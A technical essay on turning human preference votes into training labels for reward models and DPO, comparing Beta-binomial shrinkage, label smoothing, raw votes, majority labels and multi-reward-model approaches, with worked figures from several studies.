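The rows for the hardest and easiest summaries show how often the researchers agreed with one another. The hardest pairs compared two samples from the same trained model, and the easiest compared a model's summary with one written by a person. A single M for the whole dataset would shrink the hard pairs too little and the easy pairs too much, even though the developer knows in advance where each summary came from. Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons, but that figure does not belong on the scale because people who have discussed a comparison no longer vote independently.

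NVIDIA's filtered HelpSteer2 data do not belong there either, because the filter removes every split vote, which sets A to 1 and M to 0.

Ties cause a different error, because the formula applies only to pairs of votes in which both raters picked a side. MultiPref's two experts could also choose a tie, and putting their 49.9% agreement into the formula gives a negative M, which is meaningless. Kaufmann and colleagues count 26.32% of the dataset's votes as ties after removing very long responses. The weighted κ that Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref can't replace ρ either, because it gives partial credit for near misses.

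An unweighted κ on two-option votes estimates ρ, as does Krippendorff's α, a similar measure of agreement beyond chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, α is 0.118 and 2A − 1 is 0.12. The match is worse in *WorldJen*, where α is 0.273 and 2A − 1 is 0.338, so M would be 2.7 using α but 2.0 using 2A − 1. Such a gap could arise if the researchers recorded votes by model instead of by screen position, because a model that usually wins raises the agreement expected by chance, which lowers α.

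Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, provide examples of both problems. Five raters judged generated videos one at a time as pass or fail, and also compared them in pairs. On pass or fail they agreed 77.3% of the time, the same rate as the separate InstructGPT raters. But passes and fails were not equally common, so the general formula applies:

ρ = 1 − (1 − A) / (2m(1 − m)).

The reported κ of 0.49 is this ρ, and it gives an M of about 1.03 instead of 0.83. On the paired videos, agreement was 54.7% and κ was 0.35, which together imply chance agreement of 30%. With two options, chance agreement would be at least 50%, so the raters must have had a further choice, such as a tie. Using 2A − 1 here would set M at 9.7 and shrink nearly every label heavily.

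### The rule as label smoothing

Machine-learning engineers already use a simple form of shrinkage called label smoothing. It replaces a target t with

(1 − ε) · t + ε/2,

where ε is a small constant that the engineer picks. If every comparison has the same number of raters and m is one half, the Beta-binomial rule does exactly this, with

ε = 1 − w = M/(n + M).

The rule derives ε, which engineers usually tune, from agreement (A) and panel size. At A = 0.75, ε should be 0.5 for one vote, 0.25 for three and 0.167 for five. A dataset that mixes panels of three and five therefore needs two values of ε.

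For a single vote, ε = 2(1 − A), so the target for the chosen response is 1 − ε/2 = A, the agreement rate. This doesn't depend on the Beta distribution, because if one random rater chose a response and nothing else is known, the chance that another random rater would choose it too is A by definition. So a developer with InstructGPT's training raters and one vote per comparison would train on a target of 0.726 instead of 1, which corresponds to a reward margin of 0.97.

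Many datasets contain only majority labels, which can also be smoothed. At A = 0.75, 62.5% of three-person panels are unanimous. The target is 0.875 for a unanimous panel and 0.625 for a split one, so the best single target for a majority label from three raters is the weighted average, 0.78. For five raters it is 0.79. Both are only slightly higher than the 0.75 for a single vote, because a majority label does not distinguish a narrow win from a unanimous one.

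### Predictions as priors

A prior mean of one half is right when nothing is known about the responses, but usually their text is available. If one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, most people could guess the vote in advance. A model can make that guess for every comparison, and its predicted probability can replace the one half:

estimate = (k + M · prediction) / (n + M).

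The prior strength M, counted in imaginary votes, also has to rise as the model's predictions improve. In general, M is roughly the average of p(1 − p) divided by the variance of the population shares around their prior means. At A = 0.75 with a prior mean of one half, both quantities are 0.125, so M = 1. If the model's predictions account for half of that variance, 0.0625 remains and M rises to 2.

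Suppose this model predicts 0.8 for the first response. A 2–1 vote in its favour becomes (2 + 1.6)/5 = 0.72, compared with 0.625 under the plain rule. A 1–2 vote becomes 0.52, which favours the first response even though most raters preferred the second. Shrinkage toward one half can never reverse a majority like this.

Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, tested model predictions as priors on two image datasets. In one, players of online games said whether they saw a human being in each of 32,711 marked objects in street scenes, with "can't solve" as a third answer. Each object got 20 answers. In the other, professional raters answered six questions about each of 21,678 traffic signs, with five answers per question. The researchers trained an image model on part of each dataset to predict how the answers would divide, then used its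 predictions as priors for objects it had not seen. This separation is necessary because a prior from a model trained on a comparison's own votes would cause those votes to be counted twice.

They did not fully trust the model, so their prior was two parts uniform and one part prediction. For the question about human beings, it was worth three imaginary votes, with two spread evenly over the three possible answers and one divided according to the prediction. They set aside the objects that the model could label confidently. For the rest, they revealed the human answers one at a time and measured the distance between the updated estimate and the distribution of all the human answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite).

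After one answer, about half the objects were less than 0.6 away under the uniform prior, compared with nearly three quarters with the model's help. Gains were similar for the other questions, except the one about whether something was blocking the view of a sign. Few signs were blocked, and about half of those objects needed only a few answers for a nearly perfect estimate anyway. The model's advantage shrank with more answers, as the formula implies.

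The baseline in this test was effectively the raw vote share, because the researchers took the most probable value of each distribution instead of its mean, and under a uniform prior that value is the observed share. The experiment therefore compares using a content-based prior to not shrinking at all, and does not show how much of the gain shrinking toward the middle alone would have achieved. Preferences between chatbot responses may also be harder to predict than whether a blurry shape is a pedestrian.

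A model can predict the prior strength along with the mean. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of a language model so that it outputs a Dirichlet distribution for each pair of actions, and trained it on the vote counts. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) does much the same for tweets that may contain an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated part. Five readers voted on each tweet, and the model predicts both Beta parameters from its text. A single prediction of 0.5 could mean that readers will split evenly or that the split is uncertain. With two parameters, a mean of 0.5 with a large M indicates the first case, and the same mean with a small M indicates the second. The extra parameter did not improve the average predictions of Lourie and colleagues, whose best language model reached a cross-entropy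 of 0.570 on the development data for the paired actions whether they trained it this way or on plain vote shares. For labels, the parameter would be useful when new votes are added to the predicted distribution, because M determines how quickly the votes outweigh the prediction.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) places a Beta prior on the Bradley–Terry probability itself. The model takes N example comparisons that illustrate what someone prefers, then gives each response in a new pair a score and a confidence value. The mean of the Beta distribution is the usual σ(z), where z is the difference between the two scores, and the two confidence values set the distribution's strength.

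The training loss has two parts. One rewards a high probability for the response that the rater chose. The other is a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a flat Beta distribution (m = 1/2, M = 2). Hong and colleagues prove that for a single comparison the loss has one minimum, where the predicted probability of the chosen response is

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

This is the Beta-binomial estimate for 1/λ votes, all for the chosen response. With λ = 1, the label counts as one vote and the target is 0.667. With λ = 0.1, it counts as ten votes and the target is 0.917, which would be right for a single vote if raters agreed 92% of the time. The margin therefore stays finite, as it does under label smoothing. In one version, the researchers also divide λ by N, so the pull weakens as the model sees more examples.

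They tested the pull toward one half separately from the rest of the design. They reversed some fraction of the example comparisons and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two fractions was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 0.25 for the Beta version without the penalty. A constant penalty reduced the gap to 0.14, and a penalty that weakens as N grows reduced it to 0.10. With four examples, the constant penalty did better, with a gap of 0.20 against 0.24 for the weakening penalty. So the improvement comes from the pull toward one half, not from the Beta distribution alone. But the mixtures of original and reversed preferences were artificial, and the test did not measure how close the model came to the vote shares of real panels.

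These experiments use the same prior for every pair, regardless of the responses' content. Hong and colleagues note that votes on each pair could supply a more informative prior but are hard to collect. They suggest using simulated personas or a vote among several preference models instead.

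## The case for training on the raw votes

The Beta-binomial rule estimates each population share from the votes on that comparison, plus a prior. A reward model also uses thousands of other comparisons, because it predicts each vote from the text of the prompt and the responses, with parameters fitted to all of them. This pooling is the main argument for training on the raw votes.

### How noise cancels in the loss

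For a fixed margin z, the cross-entropy loss is linear in the target t, so the average loss over comparisons with the same margin equals the loss for their average target. Suppose the model has to give 1,000 comparisons the same margin, and 70% of the population prefers the first response in each. With one vote per comparison, about 700 targets are 1 and 300 are 0. Each target differs from the population share by at least 0.3, but the loss is lowest when σ(z) equals the average target, which is about 0.7 with a standard error of 0.014. With three votes per comparison, the standard error would be 0.008.

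Real comparisons are never identical, but they share features. For example, the model can learn how much ignoring the question matters from every comparison where one response does it.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They assume only that a label equals the population share on average, given the prompt and responses, a condition they call the wisdom of the crowd. Any two kinds of label that meet this condition give every possible reward model the same expected loss. With unlimited data, single votes would therefore train the same model as the population shares.

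Some evidence suggests that real reward models pool in this way. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset, shuffling the data each time. On about 25% of the training comparisons, the ten models' average score was higher for the rejected response, so they had not simply memorised the labels. On separate validation data, GPT-4's choice matched the human label 16.4% of the time in the group where the reward models disagreed with the label most strongly, and 95.6% of the time where they agreed with it most strongly. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences, but this is the pattern one would expect if pooling corrected many bad labels.

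### What shrinking does to the model

Shrinkage breaks the condition that Liu and colleagues need. If every label keeps a weight w on the votes, comparisons with population share p have an average target of

0.5 + w(p − 0.5),

and a model with enough data learns that value instead of p. The table uses w = 0.75, the weight for three raters at an agreement rate of 0.75.

| Population share p | Share learned from shrunken labels | Margin from raw votes | Margin from shrunken labels |
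|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 4.60 | 1.88 |

Shrinking can make the labels more accurate but the reward model less accurate, because the labels and the model's predictions reflect averages over different sets of comparisons. Among all comparisons with a 3–0 vote, the average share for the winner is 0.875, so that is the right estimate for someone who knows only the vote. But among all comparisons whose text implies a share of 0.9, the average shrunken label is 0.8. The reward model is given the text and not the votes, so it learns to predict 0.8 for these comparisons instead of 0.9.

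If w is constant, the favourite in each pair stays the favourite, and stronger preferences still get larger margins. A developer can also reverse the bias by dividing the learned share's distance from one half by w, which turns 0.80 back into 0.90.

This correction is only approximate when the model compares several responses to one prompt. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 98.8% prefer A to C. Matching the shrunken labels would require score margins of 1.39, 1.39 and 1.87, but the first two add up to 2.77, so no three scores can match all three labels. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit puts neighbouring responses 1.14 apart. Correcting for w then gives 84% for A over B instead of 90%.

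The effect of smaller margins depends on how developers use the reward model. When they tune a chatbot against it, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With penalty strength λ, the optimal chatbot multiplies the original odds between two responses by exp(z/λ), where z is the margin between them. Halving every margin has the same effect as doubling λ, which developers choose by trial anyway. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives a similar result for a method that skips the reward model, where the penalty strength and the noise in raters' choices enter the loss only as a ratio.

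A uniform cut in the margins would therefore do little harm, but shrinkage cuts the margin by 25% at p = 0.55, 37% at p = 0.9 and 59% at p = 0.99, so no single λ can restore all three. The chatbot's incentive to avoid responses that nearly everyone rejects becomes much weaker relative to its incentive to follow mild preferences.

### When some comparisons have more raters

The weight w grows with the number of raters. When M = 1, it is 0.5 for one rater and 0.83 for five. If the number of raters is unrelated to the content, the model learns an average weight and the order of preferences stays the same.

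Suppose instead that a developer gets five votes on each coding comparison and one on each pair of poems. A coding preference that 75% of people share then has an average target of 0.71, while a preference between poems that 85% share has an average target of 0.675. The model learns a larger margin for the coding preference even though more people agree about the poems. Varying the number of raters between pairs of responses to the same prompt can also distort the scores that the chatbot is tuned to maximise.

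One alternative is to treat every raw vote as its own training example, which weights each comparison's loss by its number of votes. This also corrects a bias in the raw vote share that arises when disagreement determines the number of raters. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of preferring the first response, two raters judge each comparison, and a third votes only if they disagree. The vote share then averages 0.728, because the panels that stop early all have shares of 0 or 1. Weighting by votes gives the correct 70%, because the first response receives an expected 1.694 out of 2.42 votes.

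The drawback of training on the raw votes is that it gives large panels too much influence. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for a comparison, but the true share is 0.9 because of a detail the model missed. Five votes on that comparison mostly reflect the same missed detail, whereas five votes spread over five comparisons reflect different ones, whose effects partly cancel.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) derives a version of this for simple models that assign a weight to each feature. With N comparisons and m votes on each, the variance of the fitted model is roughly (a + b/m)/N, where a comes from the model having the wrong form and b from noise in the votes. Adding comparisons reduces both terms, but adding votes per comparison reduces only the b term. If the model has exactly the right form, a is zero, and five votes on one comparison are worth the same as one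 vote on each of five comparisons.

The same logic suggests a better weight for the loss. If ρ is now the intraclass correlation that remains after the model's prediction, n votes on one comparison are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

votes on separate comparisons. At an agreement rate of 0.75, with a model that explains half the variance in population shares, ρ is 1/3. Three votes on one comparison are then worth 1.8 separate votes, and five are worth 2.14. These values are proportional to n/(n + M) with M = 2, so the Beta-binomial weight is still useful to someone who trains on raw votes. They can apply it to the loss and leave the target alone.

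### Vote shares, graded answers and majority labels

Single votes and vote shares lead to the same model with unlimited data, but vote shares have an advantage in a finite dataset. Liu and colleagues measure this advantage with Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value means less room for overfitting. They prove that a finer label never raises this complexity. A label is finer than another if the other equals it plus noise that averages to zero. A three-person vote share is finer than a single vote because picking one of the three votes at random gives the vote share on average. The proof does not cover shrunken labels, which have the wrong average unless p is one half.

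The researchers tested the theory with simulated labels. A large reward model supplied a preference probability for each comparison, and they drew labels with two, three or five levels that matched this probability on average. They trained two small reward models on each type of label and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark whose data differs from the training data.

| Training label | Accuracy, Llama 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2B |
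|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out data from the training set, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. The experiment supports finer labels, but its labels are unbiased by design, which may not be true of human labels.

That matters most for graded answers such as "slightly better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that this phrase means 75% of the population would prefer the response. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to developers assigning such probabilities by hand, for instance 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths of preference, and instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. With vote shares, the developer only has to count votes and doesn't need to assign probabilities, though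 the raters still have to represent the population.

Majority labels do not meet the condition. At p = 0.7, a three-person majority picks the first response 78.4% of the time, so the model learns a margin of 1.29 instead of 0.85. At p = 0.9, it learns 3.55 instead of 2.20. For large panels of m raters, Cheng and colleagues prove that majority labels inflate margins in proportion to √m, while training on all the votes gives the right margins. Extra raters also help less with majority labels. The direction of the fitted model determines how it ranks responses, and the variance in that direction falls as 1/√m instead of 1/m. This is because, with many raters, the majority is in doubt only when opinion is almost evenly split.

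Their experiments agree with the theory. On 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, each labelled by 39 people, using every label gave more accurate classifications and better probabilities than using the majority vote. The same was true of 441 ambiguous images from a larger collection. On the full collection, where labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, the two methods performed about equally.

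However, majority labels have one advantage when the model has the wrong form. Adding raters continues to help the majority method, but eventually stops reducing the variance of the method that uses every vote. This advantage applies to the ranking, not the size of the margins.

Smoothing the majority labels is a poor way to fix the margins. With the target of 0.78 that suits three raters at an agreement rate of 0.75, the margins become 0.66 at p = 0.7 and 1.18 at p = 0.9, both too small. The best solution is to go back to the individual votes. If a developer has lost them but knows that every panel had three raters, the loss can use the probability of a majority,

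3σ(z)² − 2σ(z)³,

in place of σ(z). This recovers the correct margins when there is enough data. Cheng and colleagues show that without knowing the panel size and how margins translate into votes, no method can recover them from majority labels alone.

### When the model memorises single comparisons

Pooling fails if the model can fit each label separately. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single vote favors the third response with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so full training ranks the third response infinitely far above the first. The 1,000 other votes don't help, because this model stores a separate score for each response and doesn't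 use the text.

Shrinkage is the right fix here. With M = 1, the single vote gives a target of 0.75 and a margin of 1.10 toward the response it chose, while 1,000 votes get a weight of 0.999. Zhu and colleagues use a different kind of shrinkage, moving the labels toward the model's current predictions after each pass through the data. Pairs with many votes still reach the right margin, while pairs with few votes stay near their starting point.

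Large reward models fall between full pooling and full memorising. As a simple illustration, suppose a model's prediction for a comparison gives weight h to that comparison's own label and 1 − h to an accurate average over similar ones. The prior strength that minimises the squared error is then h²M imaginary votes instead of the usual M, so a model with h = 0.5 needs only a quarter as many. With M = 1 and three raters, the votes should keep a weight of 0.75 if the model memorises completely (h = 1), 0.92 if h = 0.5 and 0.99 if h = 0.2.

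Stopping early keeps h small. During the first pass, the model predicts each comparison before training on it, so its prediction comes entirely from other data. On later passes, it can start to fit the individual label. Zhu and colleagues point out that the InstructGPT developers saw their reward model's test loss rise after one pass. For a reward model trained for only one pass, early stopping therefore provides most of the benefit of shrinkage without compressing the margins. The case for shrinkage is stronger when the dataset is small and the developer needs several passes.

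### When one vote implies an infinite margin

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward margin with βΔ, where Δ measures how far training has shifted the chatbot's log-odds between the two responses. The constant β is supposed to keep the chatbot close to the original.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that β cannot do this when the votes are unanimous. If the target is 1, the loss is lowest when βΔ is infinite, so the chatbot that minimizes the loss never writes the losing response, whatever the value of β. Unanimous votes are common when there are few raters. If 80% of people prefer one response, a single rater will choose it 80% of the time, and three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. When this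 happens, DPO treats an 80% preference as certain.

A separate reward model has the same infinite optimum, but in practice training stops before reaching it and developers often regularise the scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects the chatbot in ordinary RLHF, and that DPO loses the protection. They suggest early stopping as a partial remedy and propose a new method, identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO replaces the cross-entropy loss with

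(Δ − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the strength of regularisation and Δ is positive when the chatbot has moved toward the winner. Each vote now calls for a finite shift.

They tested both methods on a toy problem with three possible responses and one vote on each pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO chose the first response almost every time at every strength of regularisation. IPO stayed close to the original equal probabilities when regularisation was strong. On the number puzzles in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), another toy setting, DPO needed a large β to limit overfitting, while IPO's accuracy depended little on β.

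With real language models, DPO training stops long before its theoretical optimum, so β still matters. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks peaked near β = 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives each pair its own β according to how reliable its label seems. That changes how fast the model fits a doubtful label, but as long as the label is 1, the optimal margin between the two responses is still infinite.

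Shrinking the label makes the optimal Δ finite. A target of 0.75 for a single vote puts it at 1.10/β, and even a target of 0.99 limits it to 4.6/β. The full Beta-binomial correction may be more than DPO needs, because a language model also pools information across comparisons. A little shrinkage with early stopping therefore seems better than either the raw labels or the full correction.

With IPO, constant shrinkage is redundant. If the vote share for a response is s, the best Δ for that pair alone is (2s − 1)/(2τ), so a 2–1 vote produces one third of the shift that a 3–0 vote does. Multiplying every label's distance from one half by w has the same effect as dividing τ by w, and the developer has to tune τ anyway. Shrinkage adds something only when panels differ in size. Neither IPO nor shrinkage limits every kind of drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance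 Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, and both could still move far from their original values.

### When a threshold decides what to keep

Some developers train only on comparisons with clear winners. This requires a separate decision about each comparison, so the errors can't average out first. Suppose the rule is to keep a comparison if at least 80% of people seem to agree. On raw vote shares, a single vote passes with 100% and a 4–1 vote just passes with 80%. Shrinkage with M = 1 lowers both estimates to 75%, so they fail, while a 3–0 vote still passes at 87.5%. Shrinkage suits this decision if panels differ in size. If all panels are the same size, shrinkage doesn't change the order of the comparisons, and the developer can get the same result by moving the threshold.

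Filtering then biases the surviving labels. If a developer keeps only unanimous panels of three, the odds that a surviving label favours the first response are p³ to (1 − p)³, so every margin is three times too large. At p = 0.7, the surviving labels favour the first response 92.7% of the time. Shrinking them with w = 0.75 leaves the margin too large at p = 0.7 (1.52 instead of 0.85) and makes it too small at p = 0.9 (1.94 instead of 2.20). Dividing all the scores by three corrects both margins if the raters voted independently, but it cannot recover the lost data. The filter removes 75% of comparisons where opinion is evenly split and none where everyone agrees.

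Liu and colleagues tested how much close comparisons contribute by replacing some clear preferences with ties, which have a target of 0.5, in a simulated training set fixed at 32,768 examples. With no ties, the Gemma model's cross-entropy against the simulated probabilities was 6.48, a sign of extreme overconfidence. With 25% ties it fell to 0.60, and for the Llama model it fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Accuracy on RewardBench changed much less, rising from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and staying near 77% for Llama. The ties mainly corrected the size of the margins, as shrinkage is meant to do, but they pulled toward one half only the pairs that were actually close.

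## The case for keeping disagreement in the label

With enough data, a reward model trained on raw votes learns what fraction of people prefer each response, but the minority may still have almost no influence on the chatbot. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, which gives a reward margin z of 0.41, and the original chatbot is equally likely to write either. Tuning multiplies the odds of the first response by exp(z/λ), so at λ = 0.1 the chatbot writes it 98% of the time. A survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), calls this preference collapse.

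Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that each vote is a noisy reading of one true score, which makes dissent noise. Their goal is "to reproduce the observed preference fractions rather than denoise them". On this view, a 2–1 vote is information about how people's preferences differ. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes soft labels as especially suitable where the correct label is subjective. If a question has one right answer, a split vote may only mean that someone got it wrong.

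### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of causes from 100 contested comparisons in each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new comparisons from each. The table gives the main causes, and a comparison could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
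| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53, so it is easy to see why people would disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or an ambiguous prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

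That figure is probably somewhat unreliable, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the comparisons. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so length can seem to explain almost any split vote, including one caused by a careless click. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). Separating mistakes from real differences takes other evidence, such as repeated votes.

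Still, similar responses don't explain all of the disagreement. Jha grouped MultiPref comparisons by the difference in quality between the two models that wrote the responses. Expert and crowd majorities differed on 48.1% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51.4% between the least closely matched. If similarity were the main cause, the rate should have fallen as the quality gap widened. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also reports that ratings in both datasets often form clusters or opposing groups instead of varying slightly around an average, though with only three to five ratings, some clusters will appear by chance.

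### How reward models score contested comparisons

A good reward model should give a contested comparison a smaller margin than a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley–Terry models built on Llama 3 8B, training one version on majority labels and another on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

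| Test comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

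Training on every vote made the models less confident on all comparisons but barely helped them tell contested ones from agreed ones. This is a problem for the raw-vote view, although that view implies correct margins only when there is enough data. Around 10,000 comparisons may be too few, or the text may not show clearly enough where people will differ.

The researchers also measured AUROC, which here is how often a contested comparison gets a smaller margin than an agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse, scoring 0.458 and 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.482 and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. With four votes per comparison, no ties and M = 1, even a model that knew every population share exactly would score only about 0.86, because chance makes some contested comparisons look unanimous.

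Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. A difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted probability of each answer to the raters' answers. This raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting individual choices. The variance helps distinguish a population that finds two responses equally good from one split between two groups with strong opposing preferences, since the margin can be zero in both cases.

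Keeping the vote share in the label is therefore not enough. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones, with an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 higher.

### One score for people who want opposite things

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, illustrate the problem by simulating two raters' coffee preferences. One rater likes coffee iced and the other likes it hot. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and the dataset doesn't record which. A model that assumes a single rater learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

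They repeated the experiment with a language model and two simulated raters, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones. After tuning, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than the models that stood in for the raters. When the votes came from one simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences, the tuned model wrote both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who cast each vote, but the same method failed in the sentence-length experiment.

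### Matching the split with several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward function with a weighted set of reward functions. Suppose six of ten people rank hot coffee first, lukewarm second and iced last, while the other four have the reverse order. Every pair then splits 60–40 in favour of the hotter drink. If hot beats lukewarm 60% of the time and lukewarm beats iced 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model implies that hot beats iced 69% of the time, so no single set of scores can reproduce these splits. Two reward functions can reproduce them if one ranks the drinks from hot to iced with a weight of 0.6 and the other ranks them in reverse with a weight of 0.4.

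This set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated, meaning that on every comparison, the total weight of the functions favouring a response equals the fraction of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that fraction.

In this example the best single set of scores predicts 57%, 57% and 63%, so it is off by at most about three percentage points. The set of reward functions has a larger advantage when the developer uses it to tune chatbots. Tuning one chatbot to each function produces one that serves hot coffee and one that serves iced. The developer can then show users both answers, pick the chatbot that suits a user's stated preference, or choose a chatbot at random in proportion to the weights of the reward functions. For highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often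 safer.

The training procedure needs only the vote shares:

1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares, using squared error.
2. Subtract the set's current share from the vote share on each comparison. If a response won 3–1 and the only reward model so far favours it, the remainder is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.
3. Train another reward model on the remainders. A negative remainder pushes it toward the response that the first model rejected.
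4. Add the new model, adjust all the weights to reduce the squared error, and go back to step 2 until the error on validation data stops falling.

Because the procedure doesn't use raters' identities, it cannot recover the actual groups. A second population could have 20% who rank the drinks hot, lukewarm, iced; 40% who rank them hot, iced, lukewarm; and 40% who rank them lukewarm, iced, hot. Every pair would split 60–40 as before, but lukewarm would be the favourite of 40% of people instead of nobody. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes cannot settle such questions, and that a developer would have to ask people to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

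A small set can be fairly accurate. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected calibration error would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.05 for five people and 0.01 for 25. But the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even for one prompt with every population share known. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies the related problem of representing a population with a few rankings. Its general result is negative, but it proves a guarantee for single-peaked preferences, where each person has an ideal point and likes options less the farther they are from it. The hot and iced coffee drinkers in the first example fit that pattern.

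Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function, and the gains levelled off at about six. However, the single function was easy to beat because they assumed it always predicts that raters are unanimous. Predicting an even split on every comparison does better whenever the majority averages less than 75% of raters. The majority averages 63% in their MultiPref data and 74% in HelpSteer2, so a set could beat the single function there without learning anything about which comparisons are contested. Their results on Reddit summaries, where the majority averages 84%, are better evidence. In the fourth dataset it averages 76%, but the votes come from ten reward models, not people. A Bradley–Terry model would be harder to beat, since it can predict any share between 0 and 1.

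The reward models in each set differed. When they ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the correlations between pairs of models in the MultiPref set ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. But the published examples differ more in tone and emphasis than in opinion. The first five models all selected cautious, neutral answers to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, and the first and fifth selected the same response to a question about the most difficult sport.

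Shrinking the labels would also distort this method's results. Small panels add the same expected error to every set of reward functions, so the best set still has the lowest expected error on raw votes. But if labels are shrunk toward an even split, with a weight of 0.75 on the votes, a 10% minority gets an average label share of 20%, and a set fitted to those labels would give that minority twice its proper weight.

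### What small panels miss

Sampling only a few raters loses much of the disagreement in a population before anyone shrinks a label. If raters are a random sample, the probability that none of n raters holds a view shared by a fraction q of people is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a view held by 20% of people, that probability is 51% with three raters and 33% with five.

| Size of minority | Raters | Minority absent | Average vote share when present | Minority wins the vote |
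|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 73% | 37% | 3% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% | 24% | 1% |
| 20% | 3 | 51% | 41% | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 33% | 30% | 6% |
| 30% | 3 | 34% | 46% | 22% |
| 30% | 5 | 17% | 36% | 16% |

If 20% of people hold a view, a panel of three raters will show it at either 0% or at least 33%. These errors average out over many comparisons, so raw votes work for training, but no single panel can show the minority at its true size. A developer would need 14 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds the view.

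Majority labels lose far more information than labels that keep the disagreement. If 20% of people hold a view, the majority label from three raters omits that view 90% of the time and omits the view most people hold the other 10% of the time.

### Priors that add dissent and priors that remove it

Shrinking a label toward one half reduces the influence of large majorities and gives dissenters more weight, although shrinkage is often accused of erasing minority views. With M = 1, a 3–0 vote becomes 0.875, as if one person in eight had dissented, and the losing side's share of a 2–1 vote rises from 33% to 37.5%.

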